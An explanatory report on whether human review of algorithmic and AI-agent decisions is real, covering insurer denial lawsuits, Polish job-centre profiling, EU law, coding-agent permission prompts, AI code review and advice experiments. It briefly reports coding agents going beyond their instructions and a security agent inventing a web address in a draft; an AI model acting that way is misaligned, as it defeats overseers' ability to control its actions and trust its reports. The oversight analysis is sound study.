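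Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Both sides proposed that Cigna respond in January 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Patients have also sued over PxDx in Connecticut. Cigna told Healthcare Dive that the case was a baseless "copycat suit".

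### The allegations about nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group, another large American insurer, faces a class action over a tool called nH Predict. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program to deny medical coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements.

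The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Gene Lokken, 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family, who blame the algorithm, paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth has said publicly that it uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions.

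HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A target this tight would leave staff little room for their own judgement, however long they spent on a case. The complaint about Cigna is that its doctors did not look at the cases at all.

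The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only 0.2% of those denied coverage appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 180 successful appeals and 20 failed ones. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, even if every appeal reached the right result. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for denials as a whole.

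Other figures on appeals have the same weakness. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators' finding that insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials on requests that naviHealth had processed. ProPublica reported on a letter in which a member of Congress suspected that PxDx was wrongly refusing claims, because about 80% of appeals against another kind of Cigna denial had succeeded. These figures are a good reason to check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

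The Minnesota court has allowed the patients' contract claims to go ahead but held that federal law displaces several of their state-law claims (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The dispute resembles the one over PxDx because UnitedHealth's plan materials said that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have made any finding on whether nH Predict decided a patient's coverage.

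### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

In 2014 Poland introduced a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A job-centre clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the computer calculated a profile from these and from details such as age, education and time out of work. People in the first profile were supposed to need little more than job offers, and those in the second could receive most kinds of support. The third was for people the system rated furthest from finding work, and they could get few of the usual programmes.

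The computer's result was formally a recommendation that the clerk could change. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) report that clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Clerks had little time to examine the details of a case and tended to regard the computer's result as objective. Some also feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed it.

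Fear of supervisors differs from the other two reasons because it made accepting a profile the safer choice even for a clerk who had read the case carefully and disagreed. She could point to the computer if she accepted a wrong profile, but had to defend her own judgement if she changed it.

The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. Clerks entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could interpret an ambiguous answer in a way that led the computer to recommend that profile. The records would then show that she had accepted the recommendation.

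The Polish government abolished the system in 2019, for reasons that had little to do with overrides. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data the profiling could use. The Supreme Audit Office had also criticised the system. The government chose not to give it a new legal basis.

### How many cases a person can review

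A person who approves 500 cases in an eight-hour day has just under 58 seconds for each, or 54 seconds if she takes half an hour of breaks. In that time she has to open the file, read it, compare it with the recommendation and record a decision.

The same calculation shows what it would have taken to examine the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors refused in two months, if each doctor worked 40 eight-hour days:

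| Time per claim | Claims per doctor per day | Total hours | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 100 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 25,000 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 50,000 | 156 |

An organisation can calculate how many reviewers it needs before it introduces a system. If it expects 500 cases a day and a proper review takes five minutes, it needs at least six. If it employs only one, it is choosing to let most cases through without a proper review.

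Averages can hide a sensible division of time. The person with 500 cases could spend 20 seconds on each of 450 simple ones, or two and a half hours in total, and have more than six minutes for each of the other 50. This works only if she can tell which cases need the extra time. If she picks the 50 at random and 5% of all recommendations are wrong, she can expect to examine only two or three of the 25 errors. A random sample can give a good estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

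### What would show that approval is a formality

A low override rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because an approver who carefully checks a very accurate system will also change very little. The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the approver changes, and *f* is the share of right recommendations that she changes. If *f* is zero, Poland's 0.58% could mean that about 0.7% of the profiles were wrong and clerks corrected 80% of them, which would be excellent supervision. It could equally mean that 20% were wrong and clerks corrected about 3% of them, which would be almost no supervision.

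A short review time can show that a doctor did not read the files, for example if he signs 50 denials in ten seconds. Long review times prove less, since a clerk can leave a case open on her screen while she answers the phone. Better evidence that she examines cases would be that she spends longer on complicated ones than on simple ones.

An approver also needs access to information that the system did not use or might have misread. Former employees said Cigna's medical directors saw only the mismatch between a test and a diagnosis. If so, even an hour spent on each claim would not have revealed that the patient had a good reason for the test. A log of which records an approver opened would show whether she had looked for such a reason.

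Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because they measure *d*. An insurer could put claims it knows are justified among the recommended denials, count how many the doctors catch, and remove the ones they miss before any letter goes out. If a doctor catches none of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is unlikely to be above 6%. With only ten planted errors, it could be as high as 26%. The planted cases have to resemble real mistakes, and approvers who know about the test may check more carefully while it lasts.

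The insurer could also repeat the test with fewer cases per day. If the doctors then catch many more errors, the workload was the problem. If they don't, they may lack the information or skill they need, or they may be afraid to disagree. Organisations would need to repeat such tests whenever the system improves, because the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put less effort into checking a more accurate tool.

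### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must still protect the person's interests, and for contracts and consent this includes a right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene.

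Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign every decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Polish job centres formally gave clerks this authority, but fear of supervisors may have made it hard to use.

The EU Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her more information about her score and to delete data she said was wrong. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract.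 It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the bank usually cannot explain how the agency reached the score.

The SCHUFA test concerns how much a score influences the decision. A bank that reads every application carefully could still draw strongly on a score because the score is accurate. High adherence can therefore count as evidence that Article 22 applies, but it can't show that the bank's employees were careless. The court did not say what level of adherence is enough.

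Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

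Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI could matter under a law like the AI Act, which does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That exclusion might apply to a list of approved procedures. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, so the argument would not help there.

Arizona's HB 2175 regulates the doctor, so it does not depend on what counts as AI. Since 1 July 2026, a health insurer can deny a claim or a prior authorisation as medically unnecessary only after a medical director has reviewed it individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing 50 denials at once would be very hard to defend under this rule, but the law sets no minimum review time. A doctor who opens each file for ten seconds might claim to comply, and a regulator would need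 logs or planted errors to show otherwise.

### Whether people can do what oversight rules ask

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches require people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, an ability they lack. In experiments, people repeatedly do this badly and often make the algorithm's results worse when they intervene. Explanations and warnings about automation bias have not reliably solved the problem.

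He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A government may adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have considered too risky, because human oversight makes it seem safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who approved the decision, even though she had little chance of preventing the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

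Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. If they rely on human oversight, they should give evidence that it works, and the public should be able to review the justification and evidence before they go ahead. Under this rule, Poland would have had to test whether clerks could recognise wrong profiles before introducing the system.

One defence of human review is that reviewers do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that people can also protect the dignity of those affected, justify decisions and take responsibility for them. An unemployed person may value the chance to explain her situation to a clerk even if the clerk rarely changes the profile. But this defence requires the reviewer to have some real contact with the case, which a doctor who signs a batch of denials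 does not have.

Others accept that oversight often fails but think organisations can create the conditions for it to succeed. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Poland's clerks and Cigna's doctors seem to have lacked power, knowledge or both, so their record is weak evidence of what people could do with enough time, full files and supervisors who accept disagreement.

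More time would not solve everything. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no daily quota and were paid extra for accuracy, yet those with the 85% tool would have done better by accepting every recommendation. But the car-parts merchants improved on their software for products with growing sales. People can evidently improve on recommendations in some kinds of cases, so it makes more sense to demand evidence about the case in question, as Green does, than to assume that oversight never works.

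The lawsuits also complicate Green's point about blame. The doctors' names were on Cigna's denial letters, but the patients sued the company, and the judge did not dismiss the case when Cigna argued that its doctors had made the decisions. Courts can hold an organisation responsible for how it arranged the review. But an agency may still blame its own official internally, where no judge looks at how many cases she had to approve.

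Poiroux interviewed people who had introduced algorithms in their organisations, and they left the responsibility to choose with the users. This can be reasonable, since a user may know facts about a case that the designers could not have foreseen. But the people who introduce a system often decide how many cases each user handles and what information appears on the screen. If they allow a clerk 58 seconds per case, her responsibility to choose is largely nominal.

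## Software and security teams that approve the work of AI agents

Cigna's doctors and Poland's clerks had one recommendation to approve per case. An AI agent can require many more approvals because it works in steps, such as searching records, editing files and running commands. A person may have to approve each step, the finished work, or both.

### Draft reports on security alerts

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's networks for break-ins. Detection software raises alerts, and the analysts decide whether each one is an attack or harmless. Most are harmless, but an analyst still has to find out who owns the device involved and whether the outside address has a bad reputation. She then writes a report, attaches it to the alert's ticket and closes the ticket under her own name.

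*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the Companion, an agent that looks up information for security analysts and drafts their reports. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security centre for about 14 months and designed the Companion around that work. It could read data but not change any system. For the last four months, experienced analysts could use it if they wished. The researchers then compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets.

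Analysts reused all or part of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They agreed with its verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious on 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the action it proposed without recommending another.

These measures can differ widely on a single ticket. Suppose the Companion finds a laptop contacting an unfamiliar server, labels the activity "uncertain" and recommends taking the laptop off the network. The analyst keeps three paragraphs of evidence but changes "uncertain" to "benign" and deletes the recommendation. She has reversed the decision while keeping nearly all the text.

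In the study, the median similarity between draft and final report was 94.2% when analysts struck the recommendation and 97.2% when they kept it. An organisation that measured adoption by copied text would therefore hardly notice the 34 overrides.

Analysts' agreement with the verdict also needs to be counted separately from their agreement with the recommendation. On two tickets, analysts accepted that the activity was malicious but removed the recommendation because someone had already disabled the user's account or the traffic had already been dropped. Analysts also closed 26 uncertain findings as benign but removed only 24 recommendations from uncertain findings, so they changed the verdict and kept the recommendation on at least two tickets.

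The study's counts can be combined to show what analysts did with each kind of finding:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

The 69% figure for recommendations overstates analysts' compliance. On 38 tickets the finding was benign and no action was recommended, so analysts had nothing to strike. On the other 70, they struck the recommendation 34 times, or 49%.

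### What the analysts knew about their network

Of the 26 uncertain findings that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from alerts that a device had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers can use such tunnels, but so can students who run their own devices on the university network. The analysts knew that this was common there, but the Companion had no tool for finding that out.

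This knowledge can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. If 1 in 200 tunnels on a university campus belongs to an attacker and the evidence in the ticket doubles the odds, the chance of an attack is still only about 1%. At a bank whose staff have no reason to run tunnels, 1 in 4 might belong to an attacker, and the same evidence would raise the chance to 40%. An analyst could reasonably close the ticket at the university and escalate it at the bank.

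Analysts lowered the Companion's verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on only two. A system that doesn't know what is normal on a network tends to be too suspicious, which could explain the imbalance. But analysts working through mostly harmless alerts also have a reason to prefer "benign", which lets them close the ticket. Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so the study can't show whether any of the lowered verdicts were mistakes. If each of the 15 tunnel tickets had a 1% chance of being an attack, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one was.

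On seven tickets, the Companion labeled the activity malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion, whose draft treated malware cited in the alert as background as if it were on the computer. Most of the others depended on how much weight to give a sender's clean reputation against a suspicious traffic pattern. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so the analysts may have been judging whether anything still needed doing, while the Companion was assessing whether someone had attempted an attack.

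### Making a draft easy to check

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It reported its lookups as text, but they wanted screenshots of the original pages, which they always attached to their reports. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which took away most of the benefit.

Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in roughly the first four weeks. The researchers then made it capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of the centre's tickets. Banstola and colleagues conclude that a draft has to be quick to verify as well as accurate. The timing supports this conclusion, but the researchers also kept improving the Companion and helping analysts to use it, which may have contributed to the increase.

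A screenshot proves that the Companion consulted a page, but the page may have little to do with the verdict. For example, the Companion searched a public database for the malware cited as background. A screenshot of the result would have shown a real page about a file that nobody had found on the computer.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions. Drafts written under an analyst's own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2% to the final report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Part of this gain probably came from layout, since a draft in the analyst's preferred format needs less rewriting even if its verdict is no better. Analysts who wrote their own instructions may also have been keener on the tool.

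Analysts re-ran 14 tickets from the start, nine of them with different instructions. They seldom argued with the Companion, and sent it a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. In one of these messages, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from, and discovered that it was invented, as it appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup.

The analysts in this study may have been more careful than most. The centre's managers had chosen experienced people, who knew that the tool was experimental and that they would be held responsible for its mistakes. The analysts also chose which tickets to use it on, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

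### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write and run programs on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the developer by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a newer figure of 97%. Neither post specifies which users or weeks its figure covers, so the figures don't establish that approval has risen.

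Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve by reflex. But, as with Poland's job-centre clerks, people could also refuse this rarely because they review carefully and the system is seldom wrong.

Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a task. Plans may get more attention because there are fewer of them and they are easier to understand. They are also partly a matter of taste, since a developer may prefer another way to build the same feature, while few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

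Many prompts give the approver too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still miss the danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research on security warnings and phone permissions that showing people a prompt does not ensure that they understand the request or consider its consequences.

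An experiment with a planted error gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were in a study of coding. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

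*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this hypothesis, but it could also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, leaving more careless people in the late group. Anthropic's post doesn't specify how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

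By the time testers had answered 50 prompts, they may have been hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a safe one. This assumes that they rejected safe commands about as often as Claude Code users in general reject prompts, which is 3% of the time.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they worked in an environment set up for a study. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing "auto mode" as the default for many users. Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

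That figure should be read with the number of safe commands the check blocks, because a program that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic also said auto mode should not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The comparison with the testers therefore supports auto mode over approving prompts without reading them, but not over reading them carefully.

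### From approving steps to watching the whole

Some developers turn off approval prompts because they have found another way to supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops).

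Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each command in advance and seldom have to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work, watch the result and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a developer who approves everything automatically may be supervising more effectively than one who manually approves 200 actions.

Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this view. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

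The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more sceptically, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rise in interventions from 5% to 9% of turns is large in relative terms, but users still left the agent alone in more than nine turns out of ten. During those turns, they may have been watching it closely or doing something else.

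Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asked for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it before 750 sessions, so those who get that far are not typical of the people who start.

Watching an agent works best when a developer can undo its actions. She can stop an agent that rewrites the wrong function and restore the old version, but stopping it a minute after it deletes a customer database with no backup is useless. Anthropic used a model to classify the actions agents took through its programming interface and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would need to approve only one or two in advance, and could review them carefully. *From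 Delegation to Action Approval* recommends a similar division, in which low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed.

Many developers have removed permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In the analysis of 290 user reports, 80 involved automatic approval, which users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble, because people seldom report sessions that went well.

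Developers who give up approving an agent's actions in advance could still check a record of them later. But only 20% of those in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited the agent's actions, so most had only the finished code to review.

### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

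The company reached its target after ten months. By then, its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

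The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers handled the extra work mainly by approving pull requests without a written comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while these silent approvals roughly doubled.

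People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share that received comments fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 received a comment, 50 a silent approval and 11 no human review. When the volume had grown to 3.1 times that level, the numbers were roughly 65, 146 and 99, so the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have checked it, and reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. This comparison is less informative for the last months, when few pull requests lacked the label.

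Human review declined partly because of a company policy, introduced late in the period, of sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Pull requests that were reviewed with written comments remained slow. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before volumes rose, and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company's averages improved because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

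The company's target probably encouraged the change. It counted merged pull requests, so reviewers improved the figure by approving a colleague's work quickly instead of holding it up to ask questions. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the output target.

### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, and developers may also have abandoned more of their own, since an attempt takes little effort when an AI tool writes the code. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become lighter.

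The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something went wrong, fell slightly. It should have risen if lighter review had let in many more serious faults. After AI-written changes, developers opened a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than fixing unusually many bugs.

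These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. They acknowledge that counting reverts misses many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A developer can repair a fault without reverting the whole change. Someone also has to find a fault before reverting it, which may take years for a security hole and may take longer for any fault when fewer people have read the code.

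Rapid growth in merged changes can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in March and 1,250 in April, and revert 20 of the March changes in April. Those reverts are 2% of March's changes but only 1.6% of April's. If the rate based on April's merges had stayed at 2%, developers would have reverted 25 of March's changes, and the true failure rate would have risen from 2% to 2.5%. The effect is smaller if most reverts happen within days of merging.

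A flat failure rate also means more failures as output grows. He and colleagues estimate that a developer's pull requests rose to 1.8 times their earlier number and reverts to 1.4 times. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, not the rate per pull request.

To measure the harm from lighter review, the company could trace each outage to the change that caused it and record whether a person had commented on that change, approved it without comment or never seen it. Comparing these groups could be misleading, because developers may ask for careful review when a change is risky. The company could instead choose at random which routine changes get a full human review, then count the faults reviewers catch and the faults that reach customers from the other routine changes.

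## Experiments that changed the advice, the interface or the reward

Zara changed the screen for all its managers at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the later rise in adherence was due to the new figures. Other studies have tested design changes by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system. Most used chess or online tasks with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the advice was right.

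### The best move or only a warning

The working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compares two kinds of AI help. An action signal shows a chess player which move to make, while an attention signal only marks the position as critical and leaves her to find the move herself.

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. They played full games, some with action signals at certain critical moments, some with attention signals at those moments, and some without help. Chess programs play far better than people, so the players had good reason to trust the advice.

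Players did better with either action signals or attention signals than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, because players usually made the move they were shown. But on the following moves, when they had no help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide, which Poulidis and colleagues call the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on the moves that followed.

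The researchers think action signals made players put in less effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." A player who works out for herself that she should give up a bishop to attack the king has already considered her opponent's likely replies, whereas a player who copies the move from the screen has to start thinking about them when they come.

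Experts used attention signals better than novices did, and got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from them. Even experts therefore seem to have gained more from being told the move, despite the later mistakes. The summary doesn't give the size of the uncharted waters effect, so it is hard to say how much of the immediate gain players later lost.

INSEAD Knowledge also warns that a loan officer who gets used to following recommendations may struggle with cases the system doesn't cover. The experiment offers limited support for this because it measured moves within a game, not the loss of skill over months. It is more relevant to a manager who gets help with one step of a plan and has to carry out the next alone.

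### Advice for someone who will make mistakes later

The uncharted waters effect could also arise because the best move may lead to a position that is hard to play, so even a player who thinks hard about it may go wrong afterwards. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility.

A chess engine normally recommends the move that is best if the player makes no mistakes afterwards. The researchers' alternative takes into account the mistakes that people of her strength usually make. It chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

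*Q*ᴴ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *V*ᴴ(*s*′)

Here *s* is the current position and *s*′ the position after the move. *R* is the immediate reward, which in chess is zero until the game ends. *V*ᴴ is the result a player of her strength can expect if she plays on from there. The engine's usual recommendation uses the value under best possible play instead of *V*ᴴ.

Suppose an attack would give a perfect player a 95% chance of winning, but a club player only 50% because she would probably miss the follow-up. Exchanging queens would give the perfect player 80% and the club player 65%. The engine recommends the attack, but the club player would do better to exchange queens.

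Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people of different strengths play. They simulated 100,000 positions at each of five chess ratings. Compared with the engine's moves, the alternative moves raised the win rate by about 2 percentage points for fairly weak players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points for very strong players rated 2400.

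Next, 20 people played 600 games against the model. Each game began after a move that the engine, the alternative method or an ordinary human player would have chosen. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the alternative method's moves than after the engine's or the ordinary player's. At the lowest ratings, the gap between the alternative method's moves and the engine's was more than 35 points, while the strongest players did equally well after both.

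These gaps are much larger than a player could expect in ordinary games. The researchers picked positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, because detecting the usual difference would have taken tens of thousands of games.

In every game of this experiment, players took over after a move they hadn't chosen, so a lack of effort in choosing it couldn't have affected their results. The weaker players' poor results after the engine's moves must therefore have come from the positions themselves. Such positions could also explain some of the uncharted waters effect, although the experiment doesn't rule out the loss of effort that players described.

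The best recommendation also depends on how often the person will get help. In simulations, the alternative moves gave better results for players rated 800 when the system chose up to half of the moves, but for players rated 2400 only when it chose up to about 5%. With more frequent help, the engine's own moves were better because the engine could also handle the difficult positions they led to.

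The same choice could arise in pricing. An early discount might earn the most only if the manager times three later discounts precisely. The system should recommend the early discount if it will also recommend the later ones, but if the manager has to time them without help, a simpler plan may earn more, even though an expert would consider it second best.

### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

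Designers can also make a system withhold advice, usually when the advice would probably be wrong. Researchers call this abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do receive.

Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to get. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read a recommendation written with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right. The results cover the 455 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks.

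One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the system withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, the system advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen. The main measure was how often they switched.

The results depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Wolczynski and colleagues counted people as experts if their self-ratings were in the top 30%, so these experts were not necessarily professionals.

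| Result | Experts, always advised | Experts, some advice withheld | Others, always advised | Others, some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice on the last two decisions | 38% | 53% | 73% | 68% |
| Final answer right, decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Final answer right, last two decisions | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Mental burden of using the advice (1–5) | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

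Self-described experts accepted more advice after the system had withheld some, while the others tended to accept less. The two groups' responses differed statistically significantly, but the decrease among the others could be due to chance. People's accuracy did not predict how they responded when the system withheld advice, so their response seems to depend more on how much they think they know than on how much they do know.

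Participants in the abstention group had read that the system offered recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you" and that its recommendations reflected high confidence. When the system withheld advice, they saw only "No advice available." The researchers had refined the instructions with 360 other people until readers found them clear and credible.

This explanation was inaccurate, because the system withheld advice at random and the missing recommendations would have been right. A firm could honestly use the same wording only if its system selected the cases where it could help. The experiment tested only this explanation, and people might respond differently if the firm said that the system was uncertain or gave no reason for the missing advice.

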